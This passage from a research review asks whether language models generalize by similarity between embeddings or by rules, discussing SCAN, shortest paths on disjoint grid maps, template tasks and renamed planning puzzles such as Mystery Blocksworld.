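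This is the kind of overestimate that critics suspect, but closeness between single words didn't cause it. Pruthi and colleagues propose counting a combination as new only if it computes something that no training combination does. "Jump twice" meets that standard, since nothing in the training data translates as JUMP JUMP.

### "Pepulative" and its neighbours

SCAN is perfectly regular, so a learner that copies from similar examples and a learner that follows a rule will often agree. In English word formation, they sometimes differ. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues studied how GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public, turns adjectives into nouns in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (2025). Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either.

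Hofmann and colleagues made up 50 adjectives of each of these four types and checked that neither the adjectives nor their nouns occurred in the training text. They then compared GPT-J's predictions with those of two simpler models fitted to the same text, one that learns rules and one that uses the known words that sound most like the new one. For "pepulative", the rule model predicted "-ity", the usual ending after "-tive". The similarity model, when it counted every occurrence of a word, predicted "-ness", largely because "manipulativeness" is much more common in the text than "manipulativity". GPT-J also predicted "-ness".

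On the two regular types, the rule and similarity models matched GPT-J equally well. On the variable ones, the best similarity model agreed with GPT-J 69% of the time for "-ive" and 70% for "-ous", compared with 66% for the best rule model on each. Hofmann and colleagues overstate this difference when they call it a much better match, because it is statistically significant only for "-ous" and the similarity model still missed about three in ten of GPT-J's choices. A version of the similarity model that counted each word once, regardless of frequency, did worse than the best rule model.

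A further argument against rules is that GPT-J was more confident about nouns it had seen often than about rare ones, even in regular types such as "-ish", where a rule should make frequency irrelevant. But these nouns were in its training text, and a model that remembered common words and used a rule for new ones would show the same effect.

The similarity in this study is also in sound, not in embedding distance. The study therefore gives some reason to think that language models generalize from similar examples where English is irregular, but it does not show whether they rely on nearby embeddings to do so.

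Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found a pattern that suggests the opposite. As a small GPT-2 model learned to use particular constructions during training, behaviour typical of a whole class of words appeared before behaviour specific to single words. The reverse order would be more natural if the model had built its classes from individual examples. But this order doesn't prove that the model has a rule about the class. Early in training, it may treat words alike simply because it can't yet tell them apart.

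### Moving the embeddings

In most of this work, researchers change the training data and observe where a word ends up in the embedding space. The GenPROPER experiments, in which Jabbar and colleagues held out the name "Paula", show that this can mislead. Across their three versions of the training data, the average cosine between "Paula" and the other names rose and fell with accuracy on "Paula" as a subject.

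When training included no names as subjects, for example, accuracy dropped and the cosine fell to 0.037. But without such examples, the model could not have learned from other names how to handle "Paula" as a subject, even if "Paula" had been identical to them. Distance is therefore not needed to explain the low accuracy. Jabbar and colleagues also found slightly higher accuracy on COGS (98%) than on ReCOGS (92%). The formulas for names and common nouns look different in COGS but alike in ReCOGS, and they think this makes names easier to recognize in COGS.

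Showing that closeness has an effect of its own requires setting a word's position directly. Misra and Kim (2023) did this in *Abstraction via exemplars?* with BERT, a pretrained model that fills in blanks. They started from an earlier test in which BERT learns two new tokens from one sentence each, such as "I saw a wug run" and "that book was very dax!". To pass, BERT must then rank "wug" higher in blanks that call for a noun and "dax" higher in blanks that call for an adjective. Training changed only the new tokens' embeddings, moving "wug" towards known nouns and "dax" towards known adjectives.

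Misra and Kim then tested BERT on tokens it had never seen, with no further training. They reduced BERT's embeddings to two dimensions, picked random points in the region where known nouns or adjectives lie, and converted these points back into full embeddings for the new tokens. BERT chose the right token between 70% of the time (adjectives against verbs) and 93% (adjectives against adverbs), where guessing would give 50%. Position caused this result, since the tokens had never appeared anywhere and lexical exposure therefore can't explain it. Kim and colleagues' tests on COGS lacked this kind of starting point.

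Closeness to known words makes this task easy, though. BERT uses the same embedding to read a word and to predict it, and it rates a candidate for a blank by how well the candidate's embedding fits the context, so an embedding placed among nouns will tend to score well wherever nouns do. BERT also only had to choose between two categories, whereas SCAN requires a model to use the new word's own meaning in its answer. An embedding made from two numbers can encode little of that meaning.

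*Inducing Systematicity in Transformers by Attending to Structurally Quantized Embeddings* (Jiang, Zhou and Bansal, 2024) comes closest to moving an embedding on SCAN. It reports that training with extra verbs changes more than the embeddings. A transformer trained on the original data passes information between words differently for "walk around left" than for "jump around left", and scores 3.7% on "jump". One trained with 84 verbs treats the two commands almost identically and scores 100%.

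So they built both kinds of similarity into the network. One addition sorts words into a few classes by role and pulls the embeddings in each class together. The other changes attention so that a word's class determines where information goes, and its own embedding determines what is sent. They tested the parts separately on a version of SCAN with twice the usual number of verbs. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations.

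| Version of the network | Accuracy on "jump" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 40% ± 17 |
| Words sorted into classes, ordinary attention | 54% ± 18 |
| Attention by class, with a cruder way of sorting words | 78% ± 34 |
| Attention by class, with words sorted by role | 99% ± 1 |

Moving the verbs' embeddings closer together raised the score by 14 points, which is within the variation between runs. The network scored nearly perfectly only when it also used the class to decide how to process the command. Close embeddings therefore seem to help only if the network has learned, or was built, to treat close words alike in the right respect.

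The design also matches the repaired version of the critics' argument, in which a network handles the structure and the choice of action separately. Such a network can clearly produce correct answers on SCAN. It is less certain whether ordinary transformers learn to separate the two in the same way, though the near-identical attention in the network with 84 verbs suggests that they do.

The sorting was fragile. With twelve classes instead of six, the network put "jump" in a class of its own. The result also depended on how often each bare command appeared in training. With 1 or 10 repetitions of each, "jump" stayed far from the other verbs and accuracy was below 5%. With 100, the verbs were closer together and accuracy was 79%, and with 1,000 accuracy was perfect. The bare command is the only context that "jump" shares with "walk", so repeating it for every verb, rather than for "jump" alone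 as Lake and Baroni did, strengthens the only evidence that the two belong together.

On less artificial data, the strict form of the method did harm, because the right way to process a sentence can depend on the meanings of its words as well as their classes. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big or too small. "Big" and "small" belong to the same class, but "it" refers to the trophy when the word is "big" and to the suitcase when the word is "small". A looser form, which encourages similar attention without forcing it, raised accuracy on COGS only slightly, from 82.6% to 83.4%.

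## Do disjoint maps remove the similarity?

When a test holds out one verb, the training data can still contain similar verbs. Tong and colleagues tried to avoid this by teaching a model to find shortest paths on one map and testing it on maps with entirely different nodes. They consider this more faithful than a test that holds out "run" and keeps "walk". Whether it is depends on how similar the maps are in other ways.

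### Random walks first, shortest paths second

Each map is a rectangular grid of nodes, with some edges between neighbouring nodes closed. Tong and colleagues trained the model, an eight-layer transformer, from scratch in two stages.

The first stage imitated the pretraining of a language model. The model learned to continue 10 million random walks, about 1.3 billion tokens. The walks covered every map, including the test maps, so the model learned which nodes are next to each other. They were much longer than any path in the second stage, to avoid teaching the model anything about short routes. After this stage, every path the model generated was valid, but none was a shortest path. On average, the shortest path was 7% as long as the one the model generated.

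In the second stage, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned the model on shortest paths in a single map of 50 × 40 nodes, or 2,000 in all. They took the examples from 80% of the nodes and held out the other 20%. No path was longer than 20 steps. Apart from markers that open and close the sequence, an example looks like this:

*i j* : *i* E S E E N *j*

Here *i* and *j* are the names of the start and the goal, and the letters are compass directions. The goal is three steps east of the start, but the route has to go one row south and back because an edge on the direct line is closed. In the test, the model receives everything up to the colon and has to write the rest. Any shortest path counts as correct. Tong and colleagues wrote the route as directions because a model could otherwise memorize which node names follow each other.

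The three test maps have 30 × 30, 40 × 40 and 50 × 50 nodes. None of these nodes occurs in the training map, and the pattern of closed edges differs too.

### Success on the new maps

With a small number of training examples, the model found a shortest path for 94% of the questions on the new maps. The same number of examples can cover many pairs of start and goal with one route each, or fewer pairs with several equally short routes. When Tong and colleagues used up to 32 routes per pair, success fell to 82%.

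Success also depended heavily on coverage, the share of the training map's nodes that appear in the fine-tuning examples. With 4% coverage, or 80 nodes, the model succeeded 8% of the time when each start had only one goal and 29% when each start had many. With 32% coverage, adding goals raised success from 47% to 91%. At higher coverage, success reached 78% even with one goal per start. The total number of examples stayed roughly the same.

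This resembles what happened on SCAN, where networks extended "twice" to "jump" only after training on many other verbs. The explanation may be similar. In the frozen-network experiment by Patel and colleagues, further training on a few verbs spoiled a procedure the network already had. Fine-tuning on 80 nodes may likewise let the model learn something specific to those nodes, while fine-tuning on 1,600 nodes favours a procedure that also works with embeddings that fine-tuning hasn't changed. Tong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

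Tong and colleagues suspect that the model uses a simple heuristic of moving to an adjacent node that is closer to the goal. To do so, it has to keep track of the remaining distance. They therefore trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the model's internal states, to classify the distance into ten bands of two steps each. The probe was trained on the training map and tested on a disjoint one. It was right 36% of the time when it read the first layer and 86% when it read the best layer, just past the middle of the model.

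The model therefore has information about distance on maps where it was not trained to find shortest paths. The probe doesn't show that the model uses this information, and the probe itself may do part of the calculation, since a linear probe did not work well. A probe trained on one map can work on another only if the model's states for "six steps to go" are similar on both. So although the two maps share no node names, the model represents them in much the same way by the middle layers.

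The model did much worse on paths longer than those in its fine-tuning data. It solved 77% of paths with 21 to 30 steps and 53% of those with 31 to 40, and it often failed on a long path even when it could solve both halves separately. Generalizing to longer paths is a separate problem from generalizing to new maps, because the model fails on long paths in the training map as well as in new ones.

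### What the maps still share

Every route is built from the same four direction tokens. The only new tokens in an answer are the names of the start and the goal, which the model can copy from the question. On SCAN, networks had trouble producing JUMP in longer sequences, where they had never used it. The map task avoids this difficulty, so in this respect it is easier than the "jump" test.

The maps are all grids. Suppose, for illustration, that pretraining gives each node an embedding that records its column and row. The nodes at column 3, row 4 of a test map and the training map then both have the vector (3, 4), so their cosine similarity is 1. Two neighbouring nodes on the training map, at (3, 4) and (4, 4), have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The test node would then be closer to a training node than that node's own neighbour is, even though the two maps share no nodes.

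Tong and colleagues report no distances between the embeddings of different maps, so it is unknown whether their model has embeddings like these. Work on other networks suggests that pretraining could at least lay out each map in this way. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorize a graph one edge at a time. The node embeddings came to reflect distances across the whole graph, even between nodes that never occurred together in training.

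In Noroozizadeh and colleagues' main experiment, the graph consists of many long paths that branch out from one root. The network memorized all the edges and was trained to write out some of the paths in full. It could then write out other paths it had seen only as separate edges. The researchers think the geometry of the embeddings makes this possible by replacing a long chain of look-ups with something closer to a single geometric step.

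If random walks have a similar effect, then much of the model's success on the test maps came from pretraining. The pretrained model's score of 0% on shortest paths is compatible with this, because the model may already have had the information needed to find short routes without yet taking them. Elsewhere, Tong and colleagues define a valid path as one that reaches the goal without crossing a closed edge. If they used the same definition for the pretrained model, it could already reach a goal, and fine-tuning only had to teach it to go there directly.

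Grids may also be unusually easy to generalize on. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers learned to tell almost perfectly whether a path exists between two nodes of a grid, but generalized poorly on graphs made of disconnected chains. The paper suggests that grids are easier because they fit into a low-dimensional space. The results on disjoint maps may therefore not extend to networks of other shapes.

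### Separate vocabularies with the same structure

Even if each map has a grid-like layout in the embedding space, the layouts could have the same shape but lie in different directions. Tong and colleagues compare their result to a language model learning a rule in English and applying it to other languages it was already trained on. Research on such models shows that two vocabularies with the same structure sometimes, but not always, end up close together.

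Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, made a copy of English by giving every token a duplicate. Each passage of the training text used either the original tokens or the duplicates. When the two versions were equally common, the average cosine between a token and its duplicate was only 0.02. The model also predicted text less well than one trained on half as much data in a single version, so the two versions seem to have interfered with each other. When 90% of the text used the original tokens, the cosine rose to 0.28, and skills the model learned in the original version carried over better to the copy.

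*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used the same kind of copy and concluded that separate tokens alone are enough to keep knowledge apart during pretraining. These results support Tong and colleagues by showing that identical structure doesn't guarantee nearby embeddings.

But the maps still share the direction tokens, so they are not completely separate. Schäfer and colleagues note that earlier work found that shared tokens are one of the things that help models generalize across languages. In the map task, "E" means the same on every map, so it could help align the nodes of different maps.

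Relations can also make embeddings line up without any shared tokens. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trained one transformer on arithmetic in two "languages" with different symbols for the numbers. When the only operation was addition modulo a fixed number, the model generalized well in both languages, but its embeddings for the same number did not line up. One reason this can happen is that more than one way of matching the numbers preserves addition. In arithmetic modulo 5, for example, doubling every number keeps every true sum true, so 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 + 4 = 1. When training also included an operation in which the order of the numbers matters, the embeddings lined up for most of the numbers.

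Compass directions also impose an order, since going east from *i* to *j* differs from going east from *j* to *i*. That order might align the maps, although their nodes have no exact correspondence because the maps differ in size and in which edges are closed. The arithmetic result shows that a model can succeed in both vocabularies without aligned embeddings, so success on disjoint maps doesn't establish whether the embeddings are close.

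Tong and colleagues have published their code, so this would be fairly easy to check. For each test node, one could compute its cosine similarity to the nearest node used in fine-tuning, then do the same for the held-out nodes on the training map. If the test nodes were much farther away, that would directly support the claim that disjoint maps remove embedding proximity.

### Places that pretraining never covered

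*Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, an earlier abstract of the study, describes a New Yorker who has never practised in Paris. The model is more like someone who has wandered around both cities for years and then takes lessons in New York on finding the shortest route. Only the fine-tuning task is new in Paris, since the model has already encountered the streets.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) pretrained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The training data contained only code names for the cities and the answers to the questions, not the coordinates, yet the model's internal states came to resemble a map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples of a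 single task that included them.

After fine-tuning on angles, the model could also use the new cities in the other tasks to a significant degree, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use them only for distances. The angles and distances were consistent with the same locations, so a model that had worked out where the cities were should have managed every task in either case.

Park's result shows that a network with a good map doesn't automatically add new places to it. It doesn't show that Tong and colleagues' model would fail on a map missing from its pretraining, because the code names consist of familiar characters and the test was whether new cities carry over between tasks, not whether a rule carries over between maps. Tong and colleagues avoided the problem of adding new places by pretraining on every test map. They write that the model can transfer to infinitely many disjoint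 maps, but they tested only three.

### Held-out nodes did no better

An appendix to the study contains the closest thing to a direct test of whether holding out primitives within one domain inflates scores. Tong and colleagues tested their best model on two sets of questions, one using the held-out nodes of the training map and the other using disjoint maps, with 3,000 pairs of nodes for each range of path lengths.

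The held-out nodes correspond to "run" in a test that trains on "walk". The model had learned shortest paths on the rest of their map but none on the disjoint maps. If closeness to trained primitives raises scores, the model should have scored higher on the held-out nodes than on the disjoint maps. But Tong and colleagues describe the two trends as nearly identical. In both sets, success was near perfect for paths up to the longest length in training, then fell steeply for longer ones.

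Near-perfect scores could hide a difference between the two sets, but success fell in much the same way for both on the longer paths, where a difference had room to show. In this setting, then, the usual kind of held-out test did not give a more optimistic result than the disjoint maps. Tong and colleagues use the comparison only to make a point about path length, but it is also evidence against their suggestion that tests within one domain give scores that are too high.

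This evidence is limited because the model in the comparison had high coverage and a large training budget. A difference would be more likely at low coverage, where the model succeeded on as few as 8% of the questions on new maps and might have done better near the nodes it had practised on. Tong and colleagues don't report the comparison at low coverage.

Equal scores could also mean that both sets benefited equally from similarity. Every node had the same kind of pretraining, and if the maps' embeddings are aligned, nodes on a disjoint map are close to trained nodes too. The comparison rules out a large extra advantage for nodes on the training map, but not an advantage that all the maps share.

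The result may also not carry over to natural words, partly because copying a neighbour's answer doesn't work on a map. If the route from one node to a goal is EEE, the route from the node just west of it is normally EEEE, so a model that treats the two nodes alike gets one of them wrong. But with verbs, treating two words alike gives the model at least part of the right answer, such as the repetition in "run twice".

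Words also vary much more than nodes do. Tong and colleagues sampled their walks uniformly across each grid, and the same rule applies everywhere on every map. In a natural language, some words are far more common than others, some resemble many other words while others resemble few, and words with similar meanings can follow different rules, as "melt" and "disappear" do. A held-out word that resembles many words following the same rule could therefore score much better than an isolated one, even though held-out nodes scored no better than nodes on another map.

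### From one city to another

Several recent systems have been trained on one area and tested on another, but most share something important between the two. Chu, Azarijoo and colleagues (2026), in *From Symbolic to Geometric*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B to answer questions about roads, buildings and other places. They replaced each place's name with an index number and gave the model a vector that a separate encoder had computed from the place's shape and location. They then trained the model on Los Angeles and tested it on Beijing, and the other way round.

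Most results differed little from those of a model trained on the target city, in one case by only 0.01%. The exception was area estimation, which got 46% worse when the model moved from Los Angeles to Beijing. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which represents area poorly. The encoder also makes transfer possible, because it describes both cities in the same terms. Their representations are similar by design in the respects that matter for the task, and a defender of generalizing by similarity would see nothing wrong with that. But the test doesn't show how the model would perform on places whose vectors were unlike any in training.

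Driving systems raise the same issue as the maps. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), a driving module trained in one simulated town completed 94.0% of its routes' length there, 94.4% in a second town and 84.3% in a third. However, the larger network that supplies its input had seen all the towns in pretraining, so only the driving module was new to the other towns, as the paper states. *DA-Nav* (2026), on another navigation system, reports a success rate 7.28 percentage points lower in unseen simulated towns than in seen ones.

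A new city can also differ in its rules. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) fine-tunes a driving planner on three of four real cities and tests it on the fourth. Singapore is the only one of the four where traffic keeps to the left, so a planner trained on the other three has to handle left-hand traffic there as well as new streets. Disjoint maps that all follow the shortest-path rule don't test whether a model can adapt to new rules.

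### New mazes

Maze tests avoid one weakness of the map experiment because they usually show the whole maze in the question, so the model doesn't need to have explored it beforehand. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 small mazes, from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 squares. The model has to reach a treasure without falling into a lake. The table shows its accuracy when the question gives the maze as a list of coordinates. The rows differ in the reasoning the model learned to write before its answer. A* is a standard search algorithm. In the last column, the goal is farther from the start than in any training maze.

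| Written reasoning | New mazes of the training sizes | Larger mazes | Larger mazes, distant goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Coordinates and a description of each step | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Steps of an A* search | 98% | 89% | 74% |

Without written reasoning, the model solved 87% of mazes it had never seen, but it almost always failed when the goal was farther away. A high score on new mazes is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a general procedure. The models that wrote out their reasoning had limits too. The one that imitated A* solved only 11% of larger mazes that needed five turns and 1% of those that needed eight. Further training on 1,000 more complicated mazes helped considerably.

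Neuhaus and colleagues' mazes are new arrangements of familiar parts, since they all use the same coordinates and symbols. *Thinking in Frames* (2026) also changed one of the parts. It tested a model that solves mazes by generating video, on mazes with an icon the model had not seen in training. Accuracy on 3 × 3 mazes fell only from 94% to 92%. But the icon's appearance doesn't affect the correct route, so the model could ignore what was new about it.

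*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) has the strictest control over node names. It trained versions of GPT-2 on 4 × 4 grids whose nodes got new two-letter names in every sequence. A name therefore carries no information about a node's position, so the model has to work out the grid from a walk in the prompt. Neither pretraining on the test map nor a stored embedding of a node's position can help.

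One model received a walk that visited each node of a 4 × 4 grid once, then had to output the shortest path between two of the nodes. It scored 100% on new 4 × 4 grids. On 5 × 5 grids, it found only 3.6% of the paths that ran straight from one edge to the other. These paths take four steps in one direction, which is impossible on a 4 × 4 grid. After further training on less orderly walks, the model averaged 42% on 5 × 5 grids and 17% on 6 × 6 grids.

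Baumgartner and colleagues' models could therefore find shortest paths without familiar nodes, but they depended on familiar grid sizes and path lengths. This makes it more plausible that Tong and colleagues' model learned something general about finding paths. It also suggests that new node names are not the hardest part of a new map. A third model, which only learned to predict the next step of random walks, reached 98.3% on 5 × 5 grids, but that is an easier task than planning a route.

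Transfer is even harder when the available actions change. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on ten domains from a planning competition, each with its own kinds of objects and actions. It concludes that the model mainly learned patterns specific to those domains. Rewarding the model whenever an automatic checker accepted its plan did not improve its results on new domains. Tong and colleagues' test maps, by contrast, replace every node but keep the four moves and the rule for combining them.

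## Do models follow the rule when the words carry no familiar meaning?

A stricter test than disjoint maps keeps a task's rules but replaces its words with meaningless symbols or with words whose usual meanings are wrong for the task. A model that relied on what the original words resemble should then score lower. But new words can also make the task harder in other ways, so a lower score alone doesn't show that the model relied on resemblance.

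### Template tasks

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise version of such a test. A *template* is a string that may contain placeholders, written α, β and so on. Replacing each placeholder with a different symbol produces an example, and the correct answer depends only on the template. In the simplest task, the template αα has the answer +1 and αβ has the answer −1. Training might include AA, BB, AB and BA. The test then uses CC (+1) and CD (−1), whose symbols never occurred in training.

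Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a standard fully connected network, the kind Marcus criticized, can't learn this however much data it gets. Roughly, such a network's output for a new string depends on how many positions in the string match each training string. CC and CD match none of the training strings in any position, so the network has no basis for giving them different answers.

A transformer also compares the tokens within a string. Its attention scores depend on dot products between embeddings, and the two embeddings in CC are identical, while those in CD are nearly at right angles if they are long random vectors. CC therefore produces the same pattern of matches as AA, even though C is not close to A. For tasks with numerical answers and templates that don't overlap, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a wide enough transformer gets new symbols right, with an error of at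 most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *C* is a constant that depends on the task, δ controls the chance that the bound fails, and ρ measures the variety of symbols. If no symbol appears in the placeholders of more than 1 example in 50, ρ is at least 50. Adding examples shrinks the first term, but the second shrinks only if the examples use more symbols. Similarly, extra verbs helped more than extra data on SCAN. The proof covers a simplified transformer in which training changes only the last layer.

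### Copying a symbol that training never used

Comparing unseen symbols is easier for a transformer than producing them. Suppose the task is to repeat the input, training covers A, B and C, and the test is D. In the network that Boix-Adserà and colleagues analyse, a matrix multiplies the input's embedding, and the network then scores each possible output by the dot product of the result with that output's embedding. Early in training, the matrix changes by roughly a weighted sum of the terms **e**ᵢ**e**ᵢᵀ, one for each training symbol. For D, this change gives

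$$\Big(\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{e}_i\mathbf{e}_i^{\top}\Big)\mathbf{e}_D=\sum_i c_i\,(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_D)\,\mathbf{e}_i\approx 0$$

because **e**_D is nearly at right angles to the embeddings of A, B and C. Learning to copy those three symbols does almost nothing for D. Unlike in the earlier example of equality between random vectors, the embeddings here have far more dimensions than there are training symbols.

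The remedy is to add two trainable numbers, *a* and *b*, to each attention head:

$$W_KW_Q^{\top}\rightarrow W_KW_Q^{\top}+aI \qquad\qquad W_VW_O^{\top}\rightarrow W_VW_O^{\top}+bI$$

The product on the left determines which tokens attend to which. Adding *aI*, where *I* is the identity matrix, raises the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the dot product of their embeddings, so identical tokens are easy to match. The product on the right determines what information a token passes on. With *bI* added, the token also passes on *b* times its own embedding, which for D favours the output D. Training on A, B and C increases *b* because a larger *b* helps the model copy them, and this also helps it copy D.

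On several template tasks, these changes cut the data needed by about a factor of ten. They also helped slightly with ordinary text. Adding 288 such numbers to GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, lowered its perplexity on a small collection of Wikipedia articles from 64.0 to 60.5.

The proof that transformers fail to copy covers only the start of training in an attention-only network. Pretraining seems to help somewhat. Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that some heads in pretrained GPT-2 already behave as if they had a large *a*, and that pretrained GPT-2 learned to tell αβα from αββ better than GPT-2 without pretraining. On COGS, too, T5 could write new tokens but usually got the rest of the formula wrong. Copying is probably not the main obstacle for pretrained models.

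### Blocksworld under other names

Researchers often test large pretrained models by renaming the parts of a planning puzzle. In Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks using four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack). Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but calls these actions "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". It also renames the conditions, so "Block C is on top of Block A" becomes "Block C craves Block A". The prompt states what each action requires and what it changes, so these tests measure whether a model can apply a stated rule, whereas SCAN requires it to infer the rule from examples.

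Early results showed that models did much worse on the Mystery version than on the same puzzles with the usual names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) used 600 puzzles with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them with the usual names, but no ordinary model reached 5% on the Mystery version. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles and 52.8% of the Mystery ones.

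Valmeekam and colleagues also replaced the names with random strings, in case o1-preview had seen Mystery Blocksworld in training, and it solved 37.3% of the problems. They changed the prompt format at the same time, so the further drop isn't due to the names alone. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a fuller evaluation, adds a delivery puzzle called Logistics, on which o1-preview fell from 94% to 52%. The smaller o1-mini fell from 56.6% on plain Blocksworld to 3.5% with random strings.

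### How much of the gap remains

The gap has since narrowed considerably. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains. Some are far harder than the older puzzles, with up to 477 blocks. For the renamed version, they replaced every action, condition and object name with random strings. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

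| Model | Usual names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

The best conventional planning program, whose results don't depend on names, solved 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it without help from familiar words. Developers had released stronger models by the end of 2026, so the gap may now be smaller.

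A model may do well on renamed puzzles by recognizing them and drawing on its training rather than on the rules in the prompt, but this doesn't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. But it did about as well on the four it never recognized. Renaming lowered its total from 141 to 134 on those four and from 104 to 97 on the four it often recognized.

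Scores in single domains are noisy. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 renamed Blocksworld tasks but only 35 plain ones, so a difference of a few tasks means little. The totals also don't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

### Meaningless and misleading names

If models relied on similarity in meaning, a misleading name should hurt performance more than a meaningless one, because it supplies a false clue rather than just removing a clue. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, compared the two by giving models the formal rules of 35 games and asking for the exact state after five moves. They replaced the rules' terms with random strings, numbered placeholders such as "term1", or unrelated dictionary words such as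 "chair".

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |

Every model did worst with dictionary words. Świechowski and colleagues think the words' everyday meanings conflicted with the rules. Placeholders have no such meanings but look very similar to one another, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with random strings than with placeholders. Renaming also lowered performance more over longer sequences. With placeholders, the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro grew from 9 points after one move to 18 after ten.

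The choice of words can matter a lot. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B the same four-block puzzles under 20 sets of names. Some of the results follow.

| Names for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| The usual names | 96% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
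| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |

QwQ-32B did best when the actions were named with random strings, because it recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the names back. It probably recognized the puzzle because a version with random strings had been in its training data. It did very badly when the names meant roughly the opposite of the actions, as with "release" for picking up a block.

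Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that names are hardest to ignore when they belong together, like the gardening terms. But the cooking terms also belong together, and QwQ-32B did about as well with them as with nonsense words. Whatever makes a set of names hurt performance, an average over a few sets is a poor guide to how a model would do with another.

Names chosen to make a model fail can lower its score much more than random names do. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, used a simple task in which an agent fetches a key and unlocks a door. DeepSeek-R1 solved 83% of cases with the usual names, 73% with random English words and 14% with names selected to make such models fail. For o4-mini, the figures were 93%, 57% and 16%. The lowest scores are a worst case, so they don't show how much of an ordinary score depends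 on familiar words.

### Renamed actions become alike

Even when words are stripped of their usual meaning, a model can learn within a single prompt to treat them as similar. Kharlapenko and colleagues tracked QwQ-32B's internal vectors for each action as it reasoned. Over about the first 7,000 tokens, the vectors for the same action under different names grew more alike, while those for different actions moved apart. The vector for "attack" came to resemble the one for "illuminate" because both words stood for picking up a block.

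Kharlapenko and colleagues tested whether these vectors mattered by averaging them over all the sets of names and inserting the averages at an early point in the reasoning. Accuracy rose, but by less than two points on average in the clearest cases. Inserting random vectors in the model's early layers also helped, perhaps because it weakened the misleading meanings. The model therefore seems to use similarity of role when similarity of meaning doesn't help, although the experiment leaves most of the model's performance unexplained.

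### "Lava is safe"

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, the player can change the rules by moving words around, so that a wall becomes the player's character or lava becomes safe. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used such rules to create conflicts between a stated rule and a word's usual meaning. They took the probability that a model assigns to the move the rule implies and subtracted the probability it assigns to the move the usual meaning suggests. A negative result means that the model favored the move based on the usual meaning.

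With the rules in English, Llama-3-70B scored −0.18, worse than the 8-billion-parameter version. With the rules written as code, the 70B model scored +0.29. Xu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the larger model could represent the rule, but the English wording brought in associations that overrode it. This is plausible, but the code also stated the change as an explicit substitution, which may have been clearer. The test had 45 scenarios and measured only next-token predictions, so it provides little evidence about models that reason before they answer.

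A conflict of this kind separates similarity from rule-following better than nonsense words do, because the two predict different answers.

### A world with invented physics

Changing the names leaves the rules the same, so a model that recognizes Blocksworld can still use what it knows. *ORDER* (Sathi and Tiwari, 2026) invents the rules instead. A text of 342,069 tokens describes a fictitious world with its own physics, such as a "Rubescent Decay Field" that governs red objects. The main task is to list two to five objects in the order a robot can safely handle them. The score is the share of pairs of objects in the right order, so random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

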